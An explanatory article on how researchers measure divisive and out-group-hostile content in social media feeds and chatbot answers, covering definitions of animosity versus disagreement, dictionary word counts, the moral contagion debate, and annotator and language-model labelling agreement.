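# Measuring divisive and out-group-hostile content in social media feeds and chatbot answers

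## What divisive content is and where it can be measured

Divisive content is writing, images or video that expresses or stirs up hostility between groups of people. The groups are most often supporters of rival political parties, but they can also be religious, national or ethnic groups. Much of the research concerns social media, where software decides which posts each user sees first. People now also worry about divisive content in chatbots' answers to political questions.

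To show that a feed or chatbot makes people more hostile to each other, someone outside the company has to establish three things. The first is that the system delivers more hostile material than a plainer alternative would. The second is that the material is hostile and not merely political. The third, and hardest to show, is that people who receive it end up feeling worse about the other side than similar people who don't. A collection of nasty posts isn't enough, because people were nasty about politics long before feeds and chatbots existed.

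Many platforms use engagement-based ranking to order their feeds. The software predicts how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger on each post, combines the predictions into a score, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. These feeds are commonly compared with a chronological baseline, which is the newest posts from the accounts the user follows. An assistant is a chatbot that runs on a large language model. It writes each answer for one person instead of reordering other people's posts, so it has no obvious baseline.

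An audit is a test in which outsiders record what such a system delivers under known conditions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid some users of X (formerly Twitter) to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each of the platform's two feed settings, ranked and chronological. An auditor of an assistant would send it a fixed set of questions and score the answers. Both kinds of audit show what people receive, but measuring how it affects them requires an experiment.

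### Hostility and its neighbors

A person's in-group is the side they count as their own, and their out-group is whoever they see as the other side. Whether a post is about the in-group or the out-group therefore depends on who publishes it. A post about Donald Trump concerns the out-group when it comes from a liberal outlet and the in-group when it comes from a conservative one. For this reason, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) had to sort the 2.7 million posts in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* by the politics of the account before they could start counting.

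Researchers and journalists often run together five kinds of post. Here are five invented comments on the same invented housing bill:

| Kind | What marks it | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain disagreement | An objection to a policy, decision or idea | "The Conservatives' rent bill will mean fewer flats to let. Vote it down." |
| Strong partisanship | Open loyalty to a side | "Labour all my life, and I'm knocking on doors again this Saturday." |
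| Incivility or toxicity | A rude or contemptuous tone, whatever the target | "Who wrote this garbage? Total bloody shambles of a bill." |
| Out-group animosity | Hostility toward the people on the other side | "Conservatives enjoy seeing families lose their homes. They are the enemy." |
| Hate speech | An attack on people for their religion, ethnicity or similar identity | "People of that religion are vermin and nobody should rent to them." |

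Real posts often belong in several rows at once.

The most important distinction is between animosity and disagreement, because democratic politics needs disagreement. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) count a post as criticism if it objects to what opponents do or propose but still treats them as a legitimate part of politics. They count it as antagonism if it casts opponents as an enemy or a threat, or demeans them personally. They used a language model to classify more than 17 million tweets from German trending topics between 2021 and 2023. After correcting for the model's errors, they estimated that 32.7% of the tweets were antagonism and 21.1% were criticism.

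Critical tweets also spread further than antagonizing ones. They drew 2.18 times as many retweets on average as tweets that were neither, compared with 1.62 times for antagonizing tweets. Combining the two as "negativity" would have overstated the reach of hostile tweets by averaging them with ordinary criticism.

Incivility is a matter of tone, and tone comes apart from hostile content in both directions. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, labeled 2,030 memes twice, once for a rude or dismissive tone and once for intolerance, by which they mean content that attacks pluralism, for instance by stereotyping a group to disqualify it. They found 13% rude but tolerant and 6% intolerant but polite. The polite ones come to about a sixth of all the intolerant memes, and a detector of rudeness would wave them through. (The memes come from a benchmark for hate detectors, so the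 shares don't describe memes in general.)

Software developers use "toxicity" to mean roughly the same thing as incivility. The term is common in large part because of Perspective, a free scoring tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the last part of this definition describes readers rather than text, and that readers don't reliably leave. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, which suggests that a post can keep some people reading even if it drives others away. Perspective shuts down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but its definition will remain in the research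 literature because Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the tool.

Hate speech is narrower than either. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers attacks on people for their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. It leaves out states and public officials, and international human rights law has no universal definition. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026) examines tweets from seven influence campaigns that Twitter's archive attributes to governments. A detector flagged 5,457 posts as hostile to some out-group. Of these, about half attacked people for their identity, 30.4% attacked parties, ideologies or politicians, and 19.5% attacked states and their foreign policy. Only 18.7% both targeted an identity and dehumanized people or called for their exclusion or harm. Reporting all the flagged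 posts as hate speech would overstate it about twofold, or fivefold by the strictest standard. Ferrara concedes that partisan insults can carry coded attacks on an ethnic or religious group, so the share attacking identity is a minimum.

The last of these, strong partisanship, is the easiest to mistake for hostility because the two are correlated. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) counted 18.9% of left-leaning election posts and 21.4% of right-leaning ones as toxic, against 4.0% of neutral posts. Partisan posts were therefore about five times as likely to be toxic, but roughly four in five of them weren't. If a ranked feed carries more partisan posts than a chronological one, that is a reason to check it for hostility, but it doesn't show that the feed is more hostile.

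### Disliking people and disagreeing with them

The word "polarization" causes similar confusion because it can mean two things. Ideological polarization is how far apart people's positions on issues are. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own side than toward the other. Surveys measure ideological polarization with left-right scales and questions about particular policies. *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026) describes how surveys measure affective polarization. They ask people to rate each side's character traits, ask how willing they are to mix with the other side, or use a feeling thermometer. On the thermometer, people rate each group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the score is the rating of their own side minus the rating of the other side.

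Ideological polarization and dislike across party lines can follow different trends for decades. In *Political Polarization in Israel, 1992–2022*, Amitai, Gidron and Yair found that the public was no further apart on ideology than in the 1990s, but that dislike across party lines had grown since the late 2000s and reached a record high in 2022. Worldwide, *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) reports no apparent rise in ideological polarization among ordinary citizens.

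The formal model in *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) partly explains why feelings might worsen even if opinions don't change. It places voters along a left-right line, divides the line into two camps, and defines affective polarization as the average animosity across all voters. Average animosity must rise when opinions spread away from the dividing point, but it can also rise through other shifts in opinion.

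Outside the model, people's feelings toward the other side can change without their opinions changing, because they respond to what they *believe* the other side is like. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants who talked to a supposed opponent who agreed with them ended up about 5 points lower on affective polarization than those who talked to an agreeing member of their own party (the starting average across participants was 47.5). They also placed the other party's supporters about 11 points closer to themselves on the issue, although their own positions hadn't moved.

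For the same reason, the two kinds of polarization can move in opposite directions. For example, two parties' voters might move closer together on taxes but give each other lower thermometer ratings during a vicious campaign in which each side hears daily that the other is corrupt. A researcher who measured only their positions would report that polarization had fallen.

### In the text, in a reader's judgment, in the reader's feelings

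A researcher can measure hostility in the text itself, by counting words from a list or running a classifier such as Perspective. Software can do this cheaply for millions of posts, but it tends to miss context. Perspective scores a short passage without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what, so a sentence gets the same score whether it is banter between friends or abuse from a stranger. An early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic.

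Toxicity scores can also miss differences in whom people attack. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, scored 1.85 million comments from the two weeks after the Trump–Harris debate of September 2024. On Perspective's toxicity scale of 0 to 1, people who commented only on liberal channels averaged 0.252 and people who commented on both liberal and conservative channels averaged 0.247, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Lee and Kim then used a language model to identify the target of each attack by people who repeatedly posted toxic comments. Of these people, 92.5% of those active only on liberal channels mainly attacked conservatives. Among those active on both, 69.6% mainly attacked conservatives and 29.3% mainly attacked liberals. Even this method sometimes fails to identify the target. For example, "Keep your mouth shut, puppet!",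 posted under a video about both candidates, was labelled "unclear".

Another option is to have a reader judge whether the whole post is hostile, and to whom. The reader can be an ordinary user, a trained annotator or an LLM grader (a language model that scores text against written criteria). Readers can catch sarcasm and innuendo that a word list misses, but they also disagree with each other. Pournaki and Olbrich, both native German speakers who know German politics, labeled 1,000 tweets separately with the same codebook and differed on 256 of them. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.57. Ferrara gave three experts 102 posts, deliberately including many borderline cases, and the pairwise kappas ran from 0.37 to 0.50. Agreement is much higher on clear cases, but arguments about feeds and assistants are often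 about borderline ones.

The choice of reader also matters. On the conservative channels in Lee and Kim's data, toxic comments attacking Kamala Harris received 2.7 times as many likes as toxic comments with no clear target. On liberal channels, they received about a fifth as many. Likes don't measure whether readers found a comment hostile, but the difference suggests that panels drawn from opposite sides may judge hostility differently. Agreement among annotators also can't show whether a post makes readers more hostile, because they can recognize hostility without becoming more hostile themselves.

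Reaction buttons are an imperfect measure of out-group animosity because people can click "angry" at the news in a post as easily as at the people in it. Rathje and colleagues used Facebook's "angry" reaction as a proxy for this animosity and found that each extra word naming the out-group was associated with roughly twice as many angry reactions.

The remaining option is to survey people about their feelings afterward. This comes closest to answering the outsider's question, but it needs a comparison group because political feelings also change with the news, regardless of what is in people's feeds. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023 and found no significant change in affective polarization. This is evidence against a large effect over seven weeks, but it doesn't rule out one that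 builds over years. A survey alone also can't show which posts caused any change. Surveying people only soon after exposure can also pick up an effect that may not last. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, the gain in warmth was no longer detectable when they surveyed people again at least four weeks later.

Gauthier and colleagues did find that people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one ended up more conservative than those who stayed, by 0.12 standard deviations (SD) on an index of policy and current-affairs questions. The SD measures how spread out scores are, and on a bell-shaped distribution a shift of 0.12 SD would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. In the same comparison, 25.2% of the switchers called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed.

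Researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD) to put a feeling thermometer, a policy index and a toxicity score on one scale. However, the size of the unit depends on who took part. If thermometer answers in a sample have an SD of 25 degrees, a 3-degree drop is 0.12 SD. In a sample of people who mostly feel alike, with an SD of 10 degrees, the same 3-degree drop is 0.3 SD.

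## Counting words: moral-emotional language and mentions of the out-group

Researchers use a program to count the words in each post that match a word list, which they call a dictionary. They then test whether posts with more matches get more shares. Two well-known claims about divisive posts are based on this method. One is that moral-emotional language (words such as "shame" or "hate", which carry both moral judgment and emotion) helps posts spread. The other is that naming the out-group helps them spread much more.

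### From a word list to a ratio

The moral-emotional claim goes back to Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They compared an existing dictionary of moral words with one of emotional words, and used the 159 words that appeared in both (such as "hate") as their list of moral-emotional words. Another 329 words were only in the moral dictionary (such as "duty"), and 819 were only in the emotional one (such as "fear"). To check the list, they showed 50 people unlabeled sets of words from each category, and 76% picked the moral-emotional set as the one that best combined morality and emotion.

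They then counted all three kinds of word in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. To relate the counts to retweets they used a regression, which estimates how the expected number of retweets changes with one quantity while the others stay fixed. In simplified form:

$$\ln(\text{expected retweets}) = a + b \times (\text{moral-emotional words}) + c \times (\text{moral words}) + d \times (\text{emotional words}) + \text{controls}$$

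The controls included the account's number of followers, whether Twitter had verified it, and whether the tweet contained a link, picture or video. An account with a million followers gets many retweets whatever it posts. If such accounts also used more moral language, a regression without follower counts would overstate the effect of that language on retweets.

The left side of the equation is a logarithm, so each extra moral-emotional word multiplies the expected retweets by a fixed ratio, $e^b$, instead of adding a fixed number. Brady and colleagues estimated this ratio at 1.19 for gun control, 1.17 for same-sex marriage and 1.24 for climate change. The average is 1.20, the source of the often-repeated "20% per word" figure. Purely moral words had almost no effect (ratios of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.04), and purely emotional words increased expected retweets on two of the three topics.

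At 1.15 per word, three words multiply the expected retweets by 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15, or about 1.52, so a tweet otherwise expected to get 10 retweets would be expected to get about 15. At 1.20 per word, three words multiply the expected retweets by about 1.73. The model gives the third word the same effect as the first, which may not be accurate for a tweet that already contains "shame" twice. A ratio also doesn't show how many retweets a tweet would be expected to get without these words. About seven in ten of these tweets got no retweets, and a 20% increase in a very low expected count adds very few.

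Moral-emotional language is also different from hostility. One of the paper's examples of a tweet with a moral-emotional word begins "Fighting #climatechange is fighting hunger." Another calls gay marriage "a diabolical, evil lie". When Brady and colleagues split the list into positive and negative words, the results depended on the topic. For climate change, each negative word multiplied retweets by 1.31, and positive words made no clear difference. For same-sex marriage, each positive word multiplied retweets by 1.92 and each negative word by 0.87, probably because most of the tweets they collected were celebrating. The overall 17% increase for same-sex marriage therefore doesn't show that hostile tweets spread more, since negative words reduced retweets.

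One result in the paper bears more directly on division. The team estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed, then compared retweets from the same political side as the tweet's author with retweets from the other side. The effect of a moral-emotional word was larger within the author's side, by 20% for gun control and 34% for climate change. The difference for same-sex marriage was too uncertain to support a conclusion. This suggests that moralized tweets mostly circulate among people who already agree with them, whether or not the tweets are hostile to anyone.

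### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that regressions like this could support the claim. They reran the original analysis on the original data and got the same ratios. Then they applied the dictionary to six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in the collections on COVID-19 (1.15) and the Mueller report (1.28), and fewer in the one on #MeToo (0.91). There was no clear relationship in those on the 2016 US election, Brexit and the Women's March. When the team added the 2017 paper's controls to the two positive cases, the Mueller ratio barely changed, but the COVID-19 ratio fell to 1.01, indistinguishable from no effect.

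As a deliberately absurd test, they also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet and ran the same kind of regression. A higher letter count was associated with more retweets in four of the six collections, with ratios of up to 1.13 per letter. When each count was used as the only predictor, the letter count fitted the data better than the count of moral-emotional words in five of the six collections.

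The number of Ys in a tweet can predict sharing without influencing it, because in a collection of 150,000 tweets, a text feature will pass a significance test if it is even weakly correlated with something that does affect sharing. Length may be one such factor, since longer tweets tend to contain more of every letter and every kind of word. Length isn't among the controls named in the 2017 paper.

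Burton and colleagues also showed that the results depend heavily on choices the researcher has to make, such as how to treat outliers. A laboratory reaction time ten times the average is probably a mistake, and the experimenter can drop it, but a tweet with 100,000 retweets, in a collection where the typical tweet has none, might be an outlier or exactly what the researcher wants to explain. Burton's team reran the analysis of their three largest collections under dozens of combinations of controls and outlier rules. Depending on the collection and the combination, moral-emotional words raised retweets, lowered them or had no detectable effect. The median effect of the letters was positive in all three collections, whereas the median effect of moral-emotional words was slightly negative in the #MeToo collection.

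Burton and colleagues showed that a nonsense predictor can pass the same test, so passing it is weak evidence that moral-emotional words have an effect. Their finding doesn't rule out the effect, which they say may well exist.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025). They repeated the 2017 study on 849,266 messages about newer topics, using a preregistered analysis, meaning one they had committed to in advance. *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (Hendrix, 2021) described an early version of the work, which covered Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings, the border wall, the ban on transgender people in the military, the death of George Floyd and pandemic masks. The ratio in the repeat was 1.15 per word. The team also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million messages in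 total, and found a ratio of 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.20. The original estimate of 1.20 is at the top of that interval. When the team scored messages with a language model instead of the word list, moral-emotional messages still spread further than others.

Preregistration stops researchers from choosing controls after seeing which ones give the result they want. But Burton and colleagues had already argued that it isn't enough, because it commits a team to one defensible analysis when others might give different results. The pooled estimate is a better answer to their criticism, since a coincidence in one collection of tweets is unlikely to recur with the same sign across so many topics and teams. However, pooling can't remove a source of error that all the studies share. If longer posts get more retweets and also contain more moral-emotional words, averaging 27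 studies that ignore length would give a precise estimate that wrongly includes the effect of length.

Experiments are a way around this problem. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) report experiments in which moral-emotional wording itself affected whether people intended to share a message, which makes it hard to dismiss such wording as a spurious predictor like XYZ. They also found that partisans who share these messages seem more committed to their own side, but that people on the other side see them as less open-minded and less worth talking to. Intending to share something in a study is easier than sharing it in front of one's followers, so these experiments are weak evidence of how large the effect is online.

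### One list, many topics

An average ratio of 1.13 is a poor guide to any particular argument. Li, Wang and Cao (2025), in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, studied 189,872 posts about 105 controversies on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. They built their list of 1,957 words in the same way, from the overlap of a Chinese moral dictionary and a Chinese emotional one. They divided the number of these words in each post by the post's length, which addresses the concern about long posts. Their ratios are therefore for each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters, and aren't directly comparable with the American ones.

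The ratio was 1.337 for controversies about the conduct of front-line officials, such as a police officer kicking a student, 1.037 for disputes about education policy, and 0.844 for gender-based violence, where posts with denser moral-emotional language got fewer reposts.

Even the small positive effect for education disappeared or became slightly negative when the researchers kept only one post per author. About 27% of authors had posted more than once, and a few had posted hundreds of times.

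To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues argue that moral outrage spreads more when people can blame a problem on an individual than when they blame a system. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers assigned blame by topic and never measured whom readers actually blamed. The three topics also differ in many other ways. For instance, the researchers suggest that Weibo's moderators may be quicker to restrict posts that blame the system than posts about one bad policeman. Still, moral-emotional words were associated with less sharing in both the #MeToo tweets in Burton and colleagues' data and the Weibo posts on gender-based violence, even though the languages, platforms and word lists were all different.

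Some of the variation may come from the lists themselves. "I don't hate them" scores the same as "I hate them", and "kind" might be praise or might mean "sort". Burton and colleagues checked how well the 2017 dictionaries predicted human judgments of whether a message expressed moral content. On a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, the dictionaries scored 83.2% on #MeToo tweets and 51.7% on a collection that contained hate speech. That near-chance result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them to study hostility.

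The gap between dictionaries and newer tools is narrower on ordinary tweets. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a research note on work in progress, compared several methods with human labels of whether a tweet was moral. Two versions of the standard moral dictionary got 68% and 70% right, a small language model got 72%, and a model trained specially for the task got 76%. The team then used the small language model to rescore all nine collections from the 2017 paper and from Burton and colleagues. Moral content predicted more retweets in seven of the nine, including #MeToo. But the team measured moral content in general, so this result doesn't support the narrower claim about moral-emotional words.

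### Naming the other side

Rathje and colleagues counted how many times each post mentioned either party. Their list for each party combined its most famous politicians according to the polling company YouGov, all its current members of Congress, and about ten identity terms such as "leftist" or "right-wing". The politicians' account names also counted. A post that mentioned two Republicans scored 2 on the Republican list, and that score counted toward the out-group or the in-group depending on the publisher's politics.

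Their 2.73 million posts came from Facebook and Twitter, with about 827,000 from news outlets and 1.9 million from members of Congress. The regression included both name counts along with counts of negative, positive and moral-emotional words. It controlled for followers, links, pictures and video, and for whether a tweet was a retweet.

Averaged across all the posts, each extra out-group term went with 67% more shares. Rathje and colleagues describe this as 67% higher odds of a share, but their regression predicts the logarithm of the number of shares, so the figure is a ratio of shares, like the ratios above. A post that would otherwise get 100 shares would get about 167 with one out-group term and about 279 with two. Each negative word went with 14% more shares and each moral-emotional word with 10% more. In-group terms made no significant difference on average.

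The effect was much larger for politicians than for the press. It averaged 41% per term for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress, perhaps because politicians' followers are more partisan. The individual results range widely:

| Who posted | Twitter | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal news outlets | 46% | 57% |
| Conservative news outlets | 29% | 35% |
| Democrats in Congress | 113% | 58% |
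| Republicans in Congress | 180% | 65% |

*Additional shares for each out-group term, from Rathje and colleagues.*

In-group terms help check whether out-group names increase sharing only by marking a post as being about national politics, which people tend to share more. These terms mark a post as political just as well. On Twitter, each in-group term in a post by a member of Congress went with 25% fewer retweets for Democrats and 15% fewer for Republicans. Among posts that named only one side, those about the out-group got 2.3 times as many shares as those about the in-group.

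For conservative news outlets, however, naming their own side went with 23% more retweets on Twitter and 37% more shares on Facebook, close to the 29% and 35% for naming the other side. Most of the news posts date from 2018 to 2020, when Donald Trump was president, so many in-group mentions in conservative outlets were probably mentions of Trump, the most newsworthy person in the country. He was in the out-group for liberal outlets, so mentions of him may also explain some of the out-group effect there.

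Politicians' names can't explain the whole effect. Rathje and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the three lists separately, and each identity term was associated with 91% more shares, even though that list contains no one's name. The figures were 82% for each famous politician and 43% for each member of Congress.

### A mention isn't an insult

The bigger problem is that the paper's title is about animosity, but the count only records mentions of the out-group. Rathje and colleagues infer the hostility from the posts that did best and from how people reacted to them.

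The study's own examples of popular posts show that mentioning the out-group is only loosely linked to hostility. "Every American needs to see Joe Biden's latest brain freeze" is mockery. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet, with 82,886 shares, read "BREAKING: PRESIDENT TRUMP HAS BEEN IMPEACHED," which is a statement of fact, even if people shared it gleefully. A Republican's tweet asking followers to tell Chuck Schumer and Nancy Pelosi to stop blocking money for small businesses is ordinary disagreement, yet it scores 2. "They are the enemy" scores 0 because "they" isn't on any of the word lists.

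The inference also relies on Facebook reactions. Each out-group term was associated with 3.3 times as many "angry" reactions on posts from liberal outlets and 1.8 times as many on posts from conservative ones. For members of Congress, the figures were 2.2 for Democrats and 1.7 for Republicans. In-group terms were associated with more "love" reactions instead. This is decent evidence that posts about the other side tend to put people in a bad mood. Out-group terms were also associated with more "haha" reactions, which may well express a form of animosity, though not rage. For conservative outlets, this association was stronger than the one with "angry" reactions (2.5 times against 1.8).

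Later researchers tested the inference by measuring mentions and hostility separately. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* (Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Ukrainian news pages on Facebook and Twitter. Its list of out-group words was deliberately neutral: the names of Russia, its capital, currency, large cities and leading politicians. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, each out-group word was associated with 4% to 23% more engagement (reactions plus shares), which broadly matched the American result.

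For the months after the invasion, they also trained a model to detect posts that were actually hostile to Russia or Russians, such as one thanking a turtle for biting a Russian woman in Turkey. On pro-Ukrainian pages, hostile posts got 1% more engagement on Facebook and no detectable extra engagement on Twitter. Each additional word naming Russia was associated with 7% more engagement on Facebook and 6% more on Twitter. Posts expressing solidarity with Ukrainians got 92% more engagement on Facebook and 68% more on Twitter. A researcher who only counted mentions could easily have reported that hostility was increasing engagement.

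The inference holds up better in the United States, where hostility toward the other party does seem to attract engagement beyond what naming the party attracts. Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, collected 62,118 Facebook posts by American politicians, pundits and partisan outlets from July 2024. They entered mentions (using Rathje and colleagues' identity words) and hostility (as labeled by a language model) into the same regression. In the first days of the data, with mentions held constant, hostile posts got 43% more engagement than other posts on conservative accounts and about 46% more on liberal ones.

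Hostility doesn't always attract the most engagement. After a gunman shot Trump on July 13, solidarity overtook hostility on conservative accounts, with 53% more engagement compared with 20% for hostility. The same happened on liberal accounts after Joe Biden withdrew from the race on July 21 (91% compared with 79%). Researchers could reach different conclusions about what makes posts spread depending on whether they sample a quiet month or a crisis.

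### What users choose and what the feed shows

All of these studies of posts start from totals of shares or reactions, and a total mixes two things:

$$\text{shares} = \text{people who see the post} \times \text{fraction of them who share it}$$

Suppose a post with an out-group term gets 167 shares and a similar post without one gets 100. Perhaps 10,000 people saw each post, and those who saw the out-group post were more likely to share it. Or perhaps people were equally likely to share either post, but the platform showed the out-group post to 16,700 people and the other to 10,000. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know how many people saw each post, and none of these regressions includes that number. An account's follower count is only a rough substitute, because it is the same for all the account's posts at a given time, while the number of people who see each post can vary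 enormously.

The two factors also feed each other. Under engagement-based ranking, shares today earn a post more viewers tomorrow. Take an invented feed that shows two posts to 1,000 people each, and then shows each post to 50 new people for every share it gets. Two percent of viewers share the plain post, and 2.2% share the hostile one. The plain post gets 20 shares in every round. The hostile post gets 22, then about 24, then about 27, and after nine rounds it has about 299 shares in total against 180. That is a gap of 66%, almost the size of Rathje and colleagues' effect, from users who were only 10% more inclined to share it. (Some of this would happen without any ranking, since a retweet puts a post in front of new people even in a chronological feed.)

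Facebook changed its ranking rules during the years that most of the news posts in Rathje and colleagues' data come from. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that its software counted an "angry" reaction as five likes in early 2018 and as nothing in 2020. If out-group terms drew angry reactions, and those reactions led Facebook to show the posts to more people, then its ranking caused part of the effect on Facebook. Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell how much the platforms' algorithms contributed. They found no significant difference between Facebook and Twitter, so one company's formula is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but this doesn't rule out ranking by engagement in general, which both companies did.

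People sometimes share things they don't like, to warn others, to mock or to look loyal. In *Psychology of virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel point out that widely shared content is often not widely liked, which they call the "paradox of virality".

Researchers can separate what readers respond to from the influence of the feed by randomly assigning who sees what. The news site Upworthy did this for commercial reasons between 2013 and 2015. It wrote several headlines for the same article, showed each one to a random group of visitors, and recorded how many clicked. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, analyzed 43,932 of these headlines, which visitors had seen 164 million times. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, and language about group identity alone raised it by 5.9%. Headlines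 with both got 9.9% more clicks, close to their sum. Negativity about an out-group raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about an in-group.

This is the best evidence here that readers have a taste for hostility toward the other side that algorithms didn't create. The figure is also much smaller than 67%, though the two aren't directly comparable, because clicks are private and shares are public, and because one figure is for a type of headline and the other for each word. Still, the difference is in the direction we would expect if followers and feeds magnify a modest preference.

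*Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* (Aubin Le Quere and Ebersole) reports that a caching fault probably kept Upworthy from assigning headlines at random between June 2013 and January 2014. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. The Upworthy Research Archive (2024) marked the suspect tests in its data and asked seven teams that had already published to rerun their analyses without those tests. None of the teams' findings changed materially.

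Upworthy's visitors may not resemble other readers. An earlier analysis of the same archive by Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), *Negativity drives online news consumption*, concluded that negative language increases news consumption. But *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* found that negative language had no effect on average across more than 150,000 randomized headline tests on 398 news platforms, because it helped on some platforms and hurt on others. A possible reason, based on follow-up experiments, is that people looking for credible information took negative wording as a sign of manipulation, while people looking for entertainment sometimes found it more appealing. Negative language is a much broader category than negativity about an out-group, so Rasmussen and colleagues' 14.1% could still hold elsewhere, but so far it comes from one site, whose tests ended in April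 2015.

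## Judging whole posts: readers, trained annotators and language models

Word counts miss hostile posts such as "They are the enemy", so researchers also have ordinary readers, trained annotators or language models judge whole posts. Annotators follow written definitions, and models get similar definitions in a prompt. Readers, annotators and models disagree enough on borderline posts to change a study's results.

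### What readers see

Readers have knowledge that annotators and models lack. In an audit of Twitter that also used GPT-4's labels, users judged posts from their own feeds. Such readers may know that an account is a parody or that two people trading insults are friends. They are the right people to ask how a post comes across, but they are less reliable judges of what its author felt.

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, compared how outraged people felt when they tweeted with how outraged they seemed to readers. They searched Twitter for tweets on heated political topics in 2020, such as Amy Coney Barrett's Supreme Court confirmation. Within 15 minutes of a tweet, they messaged its author to ask how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing it. Democrats and Republicans then read the tweets without the authors'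 names and guessed both feelings on the same 7-point scale. In three rounds, readers guessed about 0.6 points more outrage than the authors had reported. They didn't overestimate happiness, so they weren't inflating every emotion.

Readers may overestimate authors' anger because authors write more angrily than they feel, since outrage earns likes, or because readers expect outrage and so find it. The data can't fully separate these explanations. Readers who used social media more for politics overestimated more, which suggests the second, but the correlation was only about 0.2. Some authors may also have played down their anger when a university account asked about it. Whatever the cause, reader labels are likely to overstate how angry a platform's users are, though they may still accurately describe how angry the platform looks to someone scrolling through it.

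The same team built two mock feeds from tweets whose authors had reported similar levels of outrage. One feed used tweets whose outrage readers had badly overestimated, and the other used tweets they had judged more accurately. People who saw the first feed rated the whole network's outrage at 5.82 out of 7, against 3.53 for the second. Much of that difference comes from how the tweets were chosen, since readers had already judged the first set to be angrier. But those tweets averaged only 5.30 when people judged them one at a time, which suggests that people give the angriest posts extra weight when they judge a whole network.

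In *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* (2026), Carriere rechecked the work for the Institute for Replication and found that a processing error had duplicated observations in the first three studies. All the reported effects held after the correction. This is reassuring about the calculations, but the recheck didn't test the effects on new people.

Readers' own politics also matter. *Biased Motive Inferences of Online Outrage Undermine Cross-Partisan Conversations*, with 1,897 participants, reports a partisan bias in how people explain outrage, with participants typically saying that they and their own side expressed it to raise awareness or inspire action. An audit that relies on readers therefore needs people from both parties and should report each party's answers separately.

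### Trained annotators and agreement beyond chance

Written definitions can remove some of this variation only if annotators can apply them. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate hostility toward immigrants from criticism of immigration policy in German comments on six parties' TikTok accounts. In a pilot, ten people read the guidelines and judged only whether each comment was anti-immigrant. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.175.

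The researchers then split the judgment into two questions. Annotators first said whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively, through hostility, stereotypes, talk of deportation or blame for social and economic problems. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. Six new annotators reached 0.49 on a similar measure of agreement. Most of the remaining disagreement was over the second question.

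The annotators still disagreed. Of the same 200 comments, one labeled 34.0% anti-immigrant and another 15.5%, so a study using only one of them could have reported either figure.

To calculate Cohen's kappa for two labelers, let $p_o$ be the share of posts on which they agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of labels at random. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

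Hakimi and colleagues also had an expert label 120 of the comments, which allows a comparison with the language model Qwen3.5:

| | Expert: anti-immigrant | Expert: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: anti-immigrant** | 33 | 26 | 59 |
| **Model: not** | 3 | 58 | 61 |
| **Total** | 36 | 84 | 120 |

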